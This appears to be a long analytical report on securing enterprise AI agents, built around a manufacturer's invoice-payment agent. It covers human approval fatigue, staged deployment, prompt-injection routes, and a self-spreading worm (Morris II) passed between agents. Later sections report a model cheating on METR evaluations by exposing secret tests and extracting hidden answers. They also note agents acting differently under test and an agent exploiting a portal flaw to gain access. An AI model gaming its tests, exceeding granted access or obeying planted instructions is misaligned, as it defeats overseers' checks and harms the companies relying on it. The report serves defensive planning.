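*CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders trying to stop agents with too many permissions from causing unintended harm. The access that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful, so restricting that access can reduce the agent's value. If the manufacturer lets its payment agent handle only invoices under €5,000, a hijacked agent can steal less per payment, but Harlow's €18,400 invoice goes back to the clerk.

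Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that companies restrict agents late because they don't know at first what a new agent needs and don't want to break the workflow that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". By the time a company does restrict an agent, its finance team may have organised its week around it, so a restriction that would have been a small inconvenience at the start now disrupts payments.

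Most of Illumio's respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Respondents could name only two, so some of the others may also have such limits. Illumio sells software that contains attacks by limiting connections between systems, so the finding suits its business.

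Some companies restrict agents before anyone starts to depend on them. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, CISO of the data-access company Immuta, says employees there build agents in one shared workspace. Each agent goes through a review before publication and again before it gets a new integration. The new integration is a clear trigger for the second review, something the Australian CISOs mentioned earlier were still looking for. However, employees have to wait for that review before they can connect an agent to another system.

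A CISO also needs the board to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the CISO has to argue over every restriction with the department that wants the agent. SC Media's *Loss of control* reports that only 31% of security executives in Okta's survey said they were fully aligned with their board and senior management on acceptable risk.

### Do companies keep agents to low-risk work?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and testing methods mature, they also want companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

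In July 2026, the centre's parent agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), gave less strict advice, encouraging organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as their confidence and safeguards improve. A company following that advice could eventually deploy the payment agent. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the stricter guidance, published in May, as aimed at high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, but the research firm expects other organisations to adopt it too.

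Many companies don't follow the strict version. About three in ten of Illumio's respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work, though neither task is low-risk. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Tim Chang of the security company Thales says that in some situations his customers don't deploy agents because they have no answer yet to the security problem.

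It is hard to say how much a cautious company gives up, because most estimates come from firms that sell agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business users whose coding agent works without asking permission at each step submit about 25% more code changes. But the most productive developers may have been the first to choose that setting, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

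*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, reports that 72% of security teams using AI cut the time they spend investigating alerts by at least a quarter. But 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them, so a company that waits to adopt AI may avoid some failed projects.

At the manufacturer, an agent limited to low-risk work could flag invoices with no order number. It couldn't open Harlow's contract or create a payment, so the clerk would still do most of the work the agent was meant to take over.

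### When human approval works

Human approval works best when requests are rare and the person can check them against something other than the agent's description. The clerk who releases Harlow's payment can compare the account number with the finance department's supplier list. If the software asks her to approve a database query written in code, she has no good way to judge it and no reason to expect a problem.

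The most detailed evidence on frequent permission requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had argued from an earlier figure of 93% that human review was not working as a meaningful control, but a high approval rate doesn't prove this. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too.

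Anthropic also tested how often people stop a dangerous command. According to the blog Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much stronger evidence of inattention, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue. Approving a request lets the work continue at once, while refusing it means stopping to investigate, and the previous 50 requests were probably harmless. People therefore learn that reading a request rarely makes a difference.

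Users do reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which set out a whole job before the agent starts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That is plausible, although a developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. A company could still use the idea by having the clerk approve the week's payment run as one list, with the unusual items at the top, instead of as 80 separate requests.

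Software can also review an agent's actions, as a classifier does in Claude Code's auto mode. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August (Hightower, 2026). It remained optional for enterprise customers, so their CISOs have to decide whether to allow it. Anthropic gains when customers run its agent for longer. The test also covered coding, so the clerk might do better or worse than 13.6% with payments.

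Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11%. A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't reach anything valuable, doesn't depend on recognising dangerous commands. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

### How many reviewers would a company need?

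Suppose a company has 50 agents, each taking 200 actions a day, and a person spends one minute reviewing each action:

50 × 200 × 1 minute = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours a day

That takes 21 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks. If each approval takes five minutes to arrive, an agent that needs 200 approvals a day also spends nearly 17 hours waiting.

Companies can save most of this time by reviewing fewer actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of a coding agent's actions and referred sensitive ones to a person. The table applies that 90% share to the 50 agents and adds an invented case in which 2% of actions are irreversible.

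| What people review | Actions a day | Time for each | Total time a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 hours | 21 |
| The sensitive 10% | 1,000 | 1 minute | 17 hours | 2 |
| The irreversible 2% | 200 | 1 minute | 3.3 hours | Less than half of one |
| The irreversible 2%, more thoroughly | 200 | 5 minutes | 17 hours | 2 |

The last row is probably the best use of the money. Five minutes is enough to open the invoice, check the supplier's account and ring Harlow if something looks wrong.

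Reviewing every action could also be less safe. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, there would be ten harmful actions a day. If the reviewers caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would be paying 21 people to stop one or two a day and let eight or nine through.

A company that requires human approval only for irreversible actions needs a correct list of them. Releasing a payment belongs on it, but so does sending an email, because nobody can take back Harlow's prices once the recipient has read them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also name system resets, deletion of critical records and any data leaving the network. They want the people who design or run the system to decide which actions need approval, never the agent. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly judged an action harmless would also skip the approval.

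Some harm also builds up through actions that look reversible. A false bank account number in the agent's notes takes seconds to correct, but someone has to find it before the next payment to prevent harm. The agencies therefore recommend sorting actions by impact and likelihood as well as reversibility.

The company must also know that a person gave the approval. Kevin Surace, chief executive of TokenCore, which sells this kind of product, argues in Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?* that important approvals should require a fingerprint on a trusted device, since a compromised agent could otherwise approve its own request. A fingerprint check would stop forged approvals, but it would not stop a tired clerk from approving a false payment.

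Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew that agents will move too fast for companies to govern them by keeping a person in the loop. She wants people to design and oversee the safeguards instead. The volume of routine actions supports her argument, but a manufacturer that makes 200 payments a week can still afford to have someone check each one.

### Are security teams giving agents more freedom?

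Security teams seem to be adopting agents very fast. Strike48, which sells such agents, reported a rise in adoption from 36% in May to 74%. In its second survey, 30% of the organisations using agents allowed them high or full autonomy.

The two samples aren't closely comparable. Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* describes the first as 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors at large and mid-sized companies. The second was a broader group of 534 security and IT leaders. If both samples were random, chance would shift the results by about nine points in the first and four in the second, too little to explain a 38-point gap. Differences in job titles, companies or how respondents understood "deployed" could explain much of it.

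Strike48 gives two descriptions of the 36% of organisations that ran agents. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a press release, says they did so "for a single use case", while the *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) says "at least one". The survey page also reports that 34% had run a trial and 46% were still researching. The three figures add up to 116%, so some organisations gave more than one answer.

Other surveys from 2026 are closer to Strike48's May figure of 36%. TechTarget's *The Agentic SOC* (2026), an ebook for Google, reports that 31% of 300 respondents used agentic AI in production for security operations. Kohgadai reports that 40% of 250 respondents used any kind of AI in their security operations. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools, but only 36% use them in a defined workflow. Strike48's later figure of 74% may therefore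 include looser uses of AI than its May figure did, and adoption probably grew by less than the two figures suggest.

Autonomy may have grown less than adoption. In the second survey, 30% of 74% is about 22% of all respondents. In May, 22% were ready to fully automate even the first sorting of alerts, the most basic work, although 84% agreed that agents should do it. The questions differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but the figures don't show a rush to let agents work alone.

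The security leaders surveyed in May most often said that proven results, such as a trial on their own data, would make them seriously consider an agent product within 90 days. Their main worry, cited by 71%, was that an agent might do something unintended or harmful.

Strike48 adds its own conditions for trust: visible reasoning, a full record of actions, adjustable human control, and the same output for the same input. The last condition is difficult for an agent built on a language model to meet, because the model's output is partly random.

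### Staged deployment and the ability to stop

The agencies recommend introducing agents in stages, with more access and autonomy at each stage, and withdrawing both if the agent fails. The manufacturer could do it like this:

1. The agent processes last year's invoices in a test system, and finance compares its results with what the clerks did.
2. It reads new invoices and suggests payments, but a clerk enters them.
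3. It creates payments to existing suppliers below a set amount, and a clerk releases them.
4. It handles larger invoices and emails suppliers using approved wording.

Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to move the agent to the next stage. If it handles 500 invoices without a serious error, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.6% (3 ÷ 500), provided that future invoices are similar. At 1,000 invoices a month, that rate could still mean up to six serious errors a month. The company also needs to include some fake invoices, because ordinary ones don't test how the agent handles fraud. After a change of model or connector, the agent may have to go back a stage.

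Staging also spreads the cost of controls. In Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, Amy Chang, a security researcher at Cisco, advises matching controls to a company's experience. In her example, a company just starting to use language models doesn't need to trace agents' actions. The manufacturer needs to trace them by the third stage, because the agent is then changing the payment system.

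The agencies also want companies to be able to restore an agent to an earlier version that worked. This doesn't reverse what the agent did, so the payment system needs its own way to cancel a batch of payments.

Companies seem less able to stop agents than to watch them. TechInformed reports that Kiteworks found a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points between the two. In iTnews' *The death of standing privilege in the age of AI agents*, a vendor reports that only 5% of 200 CISOs surveyed believed they could contain a compromised agent. That is hard to reconcile with Okta's finding that 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes. The figures may differ partly because revoking access doesn't undo the damage or remove an attacker who has already moved to another system.

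A stop button also depends on someone noticing the problem. Arvind Parthasarathi, whose company CYGNVS helps organisations respond to incidents, told IT Brew that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes". Automatic limits can act sooner than a person. If the payment agent normally creates 20 payments an hour, the payment system could suspend it at 40 until a clerk has checked its activity. An attacker who wants one large payment would stay below that limit, so the company also needs a limit on the size of each payment.

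These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much they reduce incidents. The agencies' guidance gives no results from companies that adopted the measures. Simple comparisons between companies could mislead, because a company with good logs will find incidents that another would miss, and so may look less safe. A fairer test would introduce a control first in randomly chosen departments and compare their losses with those of departments still waiting for it.

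The manufacturer can test its own approval step more cheaply by adding 20 fake payment requests to the clerk's queue over a few months, with a safeguard that blocks any she releases. If she stops only four, her approval offers little protection, and the company should send her fewer requests or check account numbers automatically.

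## Why would more capable and more connected agents be harder to secure?

A company that gets its current agents under control may have to repeat much of the work as models improve and departments connect the agents to more systems. More connections give attackers more routes, longer jobs let agents take more actions between checks, and agents that trust one another can spread errors and attacks. Each of these arguments has a reasonable reply, and the replies are strongest for a single agent with a narrow job.

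### What the agencies claim

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners conclude that as organisations give agents more authority and scope, the combined risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe and contain". They name four sources of risk that can interact: agents gaining more access than they should, behaviour that nobody designed, components that depend on each other, and gaps in accountability.

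Suppose the manufacturer lets its payment agent not only prepare payments but also negotiate due dates with suppliers and update their records. The agent would be harder to predict because its next step would depend on what each supplier writes. It would also be harder to observe, since a wrong entry in a supplier's record might have no effect until another program uses it weeks later. Mistakes would also take longer to contain. Finance can cancel a payment awaiting release, but it would struggle to find every decision that relied on the wrong entry.

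The agencies support their conclusion with reasoning and invented scenarios, and they don't measure whether the difficulty has grown. Their conclusion is also about the authority and scope that companies choose to give agents. It doesn't establish that a better model doing the same narrow job is harder to secure.

### How integrations multiply the routes for theft

Willison's three conditions for data theft, described earlier, give a simple way to count the routes through an agent. An attacker needs a place to plant text, some private data to steal and a way to send it out:

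routes = untrusted inputs × private sources × ways out

The table shows the count for the payment agent before and after the manufacturer doubles each number.

| | Before | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Supplier emails, scanned invoices | Messages on a supplier portal, web pages |
| Private sources | Contract store, payment records | Purchasing mailbox, staff expenses |
| Ways out | Email, web requests | Chat with suppliers, shared files |
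| Total routes | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |

Doubling the number of untrusted inputs, private data sources and ways to send data out gives an attacker eight times as many routes for stealing data. Each further connection then adds more routes than it would have before the expansion. A third input would add four routes to the original agent, while a fifth would add 16 to the expanded one. A single integration can raise all three numbers. A mailbox, for example, contains strangers' text and private messages and can also send data out.

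The 64 is an upper bound because it assumes that text from any input can make the agent read any private source and use any way out in the same session. The manufacturer can break that assumption by dividing the work between two agents, each with two inputs, two sources and two ways out. Each agent then has eight routes, for a total of 16. If least privilege removes one way out from each agent, the total falls to 8, the same as before the expansion.

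Separation can fail when one agent passes free text to the other. If the first agent summarizes an email, an instruction planted in the email can end up in the summary and reach the second agent and its data. The agencies therefore recommend strict controls on handoffs as well as separate agents for separate functions.

The defender also has an advantage, because blocking a route at any one of its three points stops it. After the expansion, the manufacturer therefore has 12 connections to control rather than 64 routes. A rule that outgoing messages may go only to known suppliers' addresses covers 16 routes at once. On this view, the work of control grows roughly with the number of connections, and only the work of testing every combination grows with the number of routes.

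The count doesn't show which routes attackers will use, and it is accurate only if the lists behind it are complete. EchoLeak worked because data could leave through an image link, a route few people would have listed. The count also leaves out fraud. To count the routes to fraud, the manufacturer would multiply the number of untrusted inputs by the number of harmful changes the agent can make.

### Can safer agents still suffer more attacks?

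Better models don't guarantee fewer successful attacks, because the number of attempts may grow faster than the success rate falls. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts in a year against the agents of a group of companies, and 1% succeed. Later the agents resist ten times better, but the criminals make 20 times as many attempts:

10,000 × 1% = 100 successful attacks

200,000 × 0.1% = 200 successful attacks

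These figures are invented and show only how the two changes offset each other. At the lower success rate, the number of successful attacks would fall if attempts stayed below 100,000, ten times the original number. With 200,000 attempts, it would fall only if the success rate dropped below 0.05%. In general, there are fewer successful attacks only when the success rate falls by a larger factor than attempts increase.

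Attempts to attack agents could become more common because companies run more agents and because attackers can automate the writing of malicious emails. They could also stay uncommon if criminals find that agents rarely obey planted text and go back to stealing passwords.

The calculation assumes that the additional attempts succeed as often as the average. The true number would be below 200 if most of them are crude copies that filters already block, and above it if attackers use agents to tailor each message to its target. Successes may also come in clusters, because an attack that works on one popular model can work at dozens of companies before the model's developer responds. Attacks transferred between models in the earlier competition, which suggests this could happen.

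For a single company, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds may matter more than the total number of successes. If the manufacturer faces 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. With 2,000 attempts at 0.1% each, it is 86%.

More successful attacks don't necessarily mean larger total losses, though. If the 100 early attacks cost €10,000 each, they cost €1 million in total. If payment limits then cut the average loss to €2,000, the 200 later attacks cost €400,000. A CISO can limit the loss from each successful attack even without control over how often criminals try or how well the model resists.

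Failed attempts also create work, because someone may need to review any that set off an alert. In the example, they rise from 9,900 to 199,800, which can leave the security team busier than before even though the filter blocks almost all of them.

### Do longer tasks leave more room for harm?

A more capable agent can complete longer jobs, so a person may check its work less often. The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times human specialists on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has agents attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance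 of success.

A two-hour horizon therefore means that METR expects the agent to succeed about half the time on tasks from this set that take a person two hours, not that the agent can work alone for two hours. A long task for the manufacturer would be moving its supplier records to a new payment system and fixing the problems that come up at each step. Preparing 1,000 invoices would not be one, because each invoice is a separate short task.

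The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had too few very long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

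The choice of tasks affects the results too. METR (2026) changed its task set and testing software in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

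Measurements from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to criticise estimates of long horizons, and raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and broken tools.

| Agents tested on | Success rate | Task length for a person | Reported by |
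|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks (Opus 4.6) | 50% | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| METR's tasks (Mythos Preview) | 80% | 4 hours | Naam |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 46% | 2 to 4 hours | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 35% | 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's internal work, adjusted | 80% | 16 minutes | Naam |
| Google's internal work | 80% | 9 minutes | Naam |

Part of the gap exists because METR times specialists who are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Another part exists because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, while real work is often vague. The manufacturer's work is probably closer to the lower rows.

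Even so, OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks still fails more than half of them, and it has full access the whole time. It can also look reliable enough that a busy department stops checking its work.

In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that software can check but remained weaker where a task needed judgement. When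 METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

That imbalance matters for security because many of an agent's risky decisions depend on judgement. Software can check whether a payment matches an invoice, but it can't easily check whether a price dispute with Harlow is over. If agents learn to carry out long jobs before they learn to recognise such problems, they will be able to do more damage while trying to do what they were asked.

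### From more actions to more mistakes

Suppose the payment agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful mistake at each action, and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through a whole job without one depends on its length:

20 actions: 0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

500 actions: 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

To complete 500 actions as safely as 20, the agent would need a mistake rate of about 0.004% per action, one twenty-fifth of the original. A better model might achieve that, and it might also correct its own mistakes, which isn't included in the calculation.

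Longer jobs don't always require proportionally more actions either. METR finds that agents usually take fewer actions than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. The company can also decide where to put the checks. For example, the manufacturer can have someone compare the first 50 supplier records with the originals before the new payment system is finished. But every pause gives up some of the time the agent saves, and reviewers have limited time, so companies will be tempted to check less as the agents get better.

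### What can a stronger model do with the same access?

A CISO can see from a permission list what an agent is allowed to access, but not how well it can find other ways in. Suppose two versions of the payment agent have the same mailbox login and the same internet connection, and each needs an order number from a locked supplier portal. The weaker version reports that it can't find the number. The stronger one might find a flaw in the portal and get in, as OpenAI's research agent did on the Medicare site. The stronger version can therefore do much more harm with the same permissions.

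A more capable agent is also more useful to someone who hijacks it. Given a vague instruction, a weak agent may produce nothing useful to the attacker, while a stronger one could work out which contracts are valuable and where to find them.

But the same ability can also make an agent safer. A stronger model is more likely to understand that "close Harlow's open invoices" means paying them. It may also recognise that an invoice asking the reader to hide a new bank account is suspicious. In the results reported earlier, newer models resisted prompt injection better than older ones from the same developer, though general ability predicted resistance only weakly.

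A capable model also doesn't necessarily follow the rules. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

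A weaker model might not have managed either trick. But the result doesn't show that cheating always rises with ability, because METR thinks the instructions in its software can also affect the cheating rate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, so the post is less likely to exaggerate a problem with OpenAI's model.

The agent's ability matters most to the manufacturer where a limit depends on the agent following instructions. An instruction not to release payments may work better with a model that follows instructions well, but a payment system that rejects the agent's login works the same with any model, unless the model can find a flaw in it. A CISO planning for stronger agents would therefore move as many rules as possible out of the instructions and into the surrounding systems, and keep those systems patched.

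### How does trouble spread between agents?

When several agents divide up a job, each acts on what the others tell it. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its single payment agent with four:

1. An invoice agent reads Harlow's attachment and mistakes the bank's reference number for a new account number.
2. A records agent receives the number from its colleague and saves it as Harlow's account.
3. A payment agent finds the number in the supplier record and uses it without looking at the attachment.
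4. A reporting agent compares the payment with the record, finds that they match, and tells the clerk that the account is correct.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misinformation loop", in which agents keep repeating each other's output until a small error looks like an agreed fact. For example, three agents may appear to confirm a number when they all rely on the same mistake.

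An attack can follow the same path. If the attachment contains an instruction and the invoice agent copies it into its message, the records agent may obey it because the message comes from an agent it trusts. In the scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, several flaws combine to cause the failure. Overloaded agents accept each other's false output, and one of them then picks a malicious outside tool. The tool sends back instructions that compromise another agent and expose confidential data.

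Even a single agent can feed the effects of an attack back to itself. Baek and colleagues describe a loop in which text planted in an email changes an agent's decision, the decision changes a record, and the agent later reads that record as fact. Deleting the email at that point doesn't correct the record.

There is some experimental evidence that attacks can spread from one agent to another. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a demonstration "worm" for AI email assistants. Their email contained instructions that made an assistant leak personal data and repeat the instructions in its replies, which carried them to the next assistant. The researchers ran it on assistants they had built themselves, so the experiment does not show how often such an attack would succeed against a company's protected agents.

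There is little evidence on more complex systems, because most of the attack studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed tested a single agent. Abuadbba and colleagues argue that agents that are secure individually can still be insecure as a group, because one bad message can pass along a chain of delegated tasks. They report no experiments, and two of them also worked on the review by Baek and colleagues, so the two works aren't independent.

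A simple calculation shows why the number of connections matters. Suppose a compromised agent sends messages to ten others, and each has a 5% chance of obeying the planted instruction:

10 × 5% = 0.5 newly compromised agents on average

Since each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the attack usually dies out. If the company connects each agent to 30 others, the average rises to 1.5 and the attack can keep growing. Better models could bring the average back below one, since it would fall to 0.75 if each agent had a 2.5% chance of obeying a malicious message. The calculation assumes a large network in which each message reaches an agent that the attack hasn't reached before, but it shows how adding connections can turn contained incidents into spreading ones even if no agent becomes more vulnerable.

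Companies can restrict what passes between agents. If the invoice agent can send only an amount and an order number, in fixed fields, it can't pass planted sentences to the payment agent. The payment agent can get the account number from the approved supplier list instead of relying on another agent for it. Encrypting and authenticating messages helps protect against impostors, which matters most for an agent that gives approvals, but a genuine agent can still send false information.

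Several agents can also be safer than one when they check each other independently. If two agents each miss 10% of false invoices and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of them. But if they use the same model and read the same supplier record, they may miss the same 10%. The agencies recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also having a person approve high-stakes ones. Requiring agreement would protect the manufacturer more if one agent checked the invoice and the other checked a source that the invoice's sender couldn't influence.

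### Why can a passed test mislead?

An agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use. The agencies warn that agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation because developers train them to perform well on tests. They also warn that current security evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions, and that small changes in wording can affect the results. They say these weaknesses make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

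A test of the payment agent could be misleading if it used a folder of fake invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd". A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and take extra care. Even if it doesn't, it may do well because the fake invoices are tidier than real ones.

METR's time horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of a misleading score, because the result depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating as success. A company could have the same problem if its agent passed a test by reading the expected results from a folder that someone forgot to lock.

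Better tests can remove some of these clues. The manufacturer can copy real invoices, change one detail in each, and mix them into the agent's ordinary work, while blocking any resulting payments. It can also keep monitoring the agent after approval, which gives the best evidence of how it behaves in real use. But monitoring reveals rare failures late, and it can't show how the agent would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

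Agents also need retesting after updates. If the supplier replaces the model, the 500 error-free invoices from the manufacturer's trial are evidence only about the old version. The new model may be safer, but the company won't know until it repeats the test. An agent with one model and five connectors, each updated four times a year, changes 24 times a year. If each retest takes half a working day, retesting that one agent takes 12 working days a year.

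Automation can reduce this work, because the company can save its test cases and run them overnight after every update. The saved cases also need updating, since fixed tests may miss new attacks or new abilities. The manufacturer could also postpone updates, but that would delay their security improvements.

Specialists also struggle to keep up with new models. METR runs each task six times for a new model, and the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day. In practice, repairs, repeated runs and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. After an update in May 2026, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published time horizon. Most companies have fewer people for this work, although they need to test only the jobs they give their own agents.

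### One agent or the whole company

The replies above are strongest when the CISO considers one agent at a time. A better model, tighter permissions and an automated test can each make the payment agent easier to secure. But sales, purchasing and personnel may each add their own agents.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 50 |
| Security work for each agent | 10 hours a month | 4 hours a month |
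| Total for individual agents | 100 hours a month | 200 hours a month |
| Possible pairs of agents | 45 | 1,225 |

In this invented example, the work per agent falls by 60% but the total doubles to 200 hours. To keep the total at 100 hours, the company would have to cut the work to two hours per agent. The last row is another upper bound, because most pairs of agents will have no reason to exchange messages. Someone still has to make sure that they can't, and the 200 hours don't include work on the connections.

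Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* reports that in a survey from the last quarter of 2025, 56% of generative AI decision-makers called the uncontrolled growth of agents a current challenge. Forrester expects the problem to get worse and argues that traditional controls can't scale to hundreds of agents. It uses these points to promote a longer report and a paid service. The survey shows that respondents find the growth difficult, but it doesn't measure how much work the growth causes.

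The use of each agent can also grow, so counting agents can miss much of the growth in what they do. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Few manufacturers will see anything similar.

Shared controls can slow the growth in total security work. A gateway that checks every agent's outgoing messages takes effort to build, but connecting a fiftieth agent to it takes little extra work. Standard permissions for common jobs also save time, and retiring unused agents removes their access and connections. However, a flaw in the gateway would expose all 50 agents at once.

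The people who approve agents also see only part of the work of securing them. A finance director who wants one more agent can weigh its benefits against four hours of security work a month, but the CISO also has to work out which of the other 50 agents will act on what the new one writes.

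## Do the forecasts and the record so far show it getting harder?

Most forecasts predict more incidents involving agents, and many such incidents became public in 2026. But companies were also running more agents and looking harder for problems. No public source seems to give the number of incidents per agent, counted the same way over several years, which would show whether the problem itself is getting harder.

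### What Arkose's respondents expected

In February 2026, Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and online fraud, surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations. Of these, 97% expected a "material" security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months, and 49% expected one within six. On average, their organisations spent about 6% of their security budgets on agent risk.

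Arkose's definition of a material incident includes financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure. It covers both outside attacks and failures of a company's own agents, so a criminal's agent opening fake accounts would count even at a company that runs no agents.

The published results don't show whether the leaders expected the incident at their own company or anywhere. If anywhere counts, the Hugging Face breach in July fulfilled both forecasts. If they meant their own companies, Arkose would have to ask them again after February 2027 to check the forecasts. Some might not know the answer, since only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

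Arkose presents the 6% as a sign that companies are unprepared. It could be, but the right share depends on how much of a company's risk comes from agents, which the survey didn't measure. A further 10% of organisations don't track agent risk separately.

Spending on AI security is likely to rise in any case. In August, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would grow by 68.7% in 2027 to almost $4.8 billion, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. But companies would spend more if they had more AI to protect, even if protecting it got no harder.

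### Why expecting an incident is different

A CISO can be nearly certain of an incident next year without thinking that agents are getting harder to secure. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident then depends on how many agents the company has:

10 agents: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

200 agents: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

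If better controls halve each agent's risk to 1%, the company with 200 agents still has an 87% chance of an incident (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Its CISO would be right to expect one even though each agent had become safer. The CISO's job as a whole may still have become harder, as in the earlier example of security hours.

No published survey seems to have asked CISOs directly whether they expect agents to become harder to secure. The closest was Arkose's, in which 78% of respondents believed their current tools could recognise malicious agents and about 72% were concerned about whether the tools would keep up. If everyone answered both questions, at least half held both views. However, 88% expected to have defined or advanced governance of agents within three years, although 57% had no formal controls yet. Many respondents therefore expected both the threat and their own controls to develop.

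Other surveys cover a related question. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security vendor Rubrik supported, reports that nine in ten organisations expected more disruptive incidents involving agents. That increase could come from growth alone, as the calculation shows.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But according to its title, the chart shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased, so the 87% may be the share who saw any increase. Either way, the question was about the past year.

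A survey could test the expectation that agents will get harder to secure by asking CISOs how many hours a month they spend securing one agent with a fixed job, how many they spent a year ago, and how many they expect to spend next year.

### Forrester's prediction for 2026

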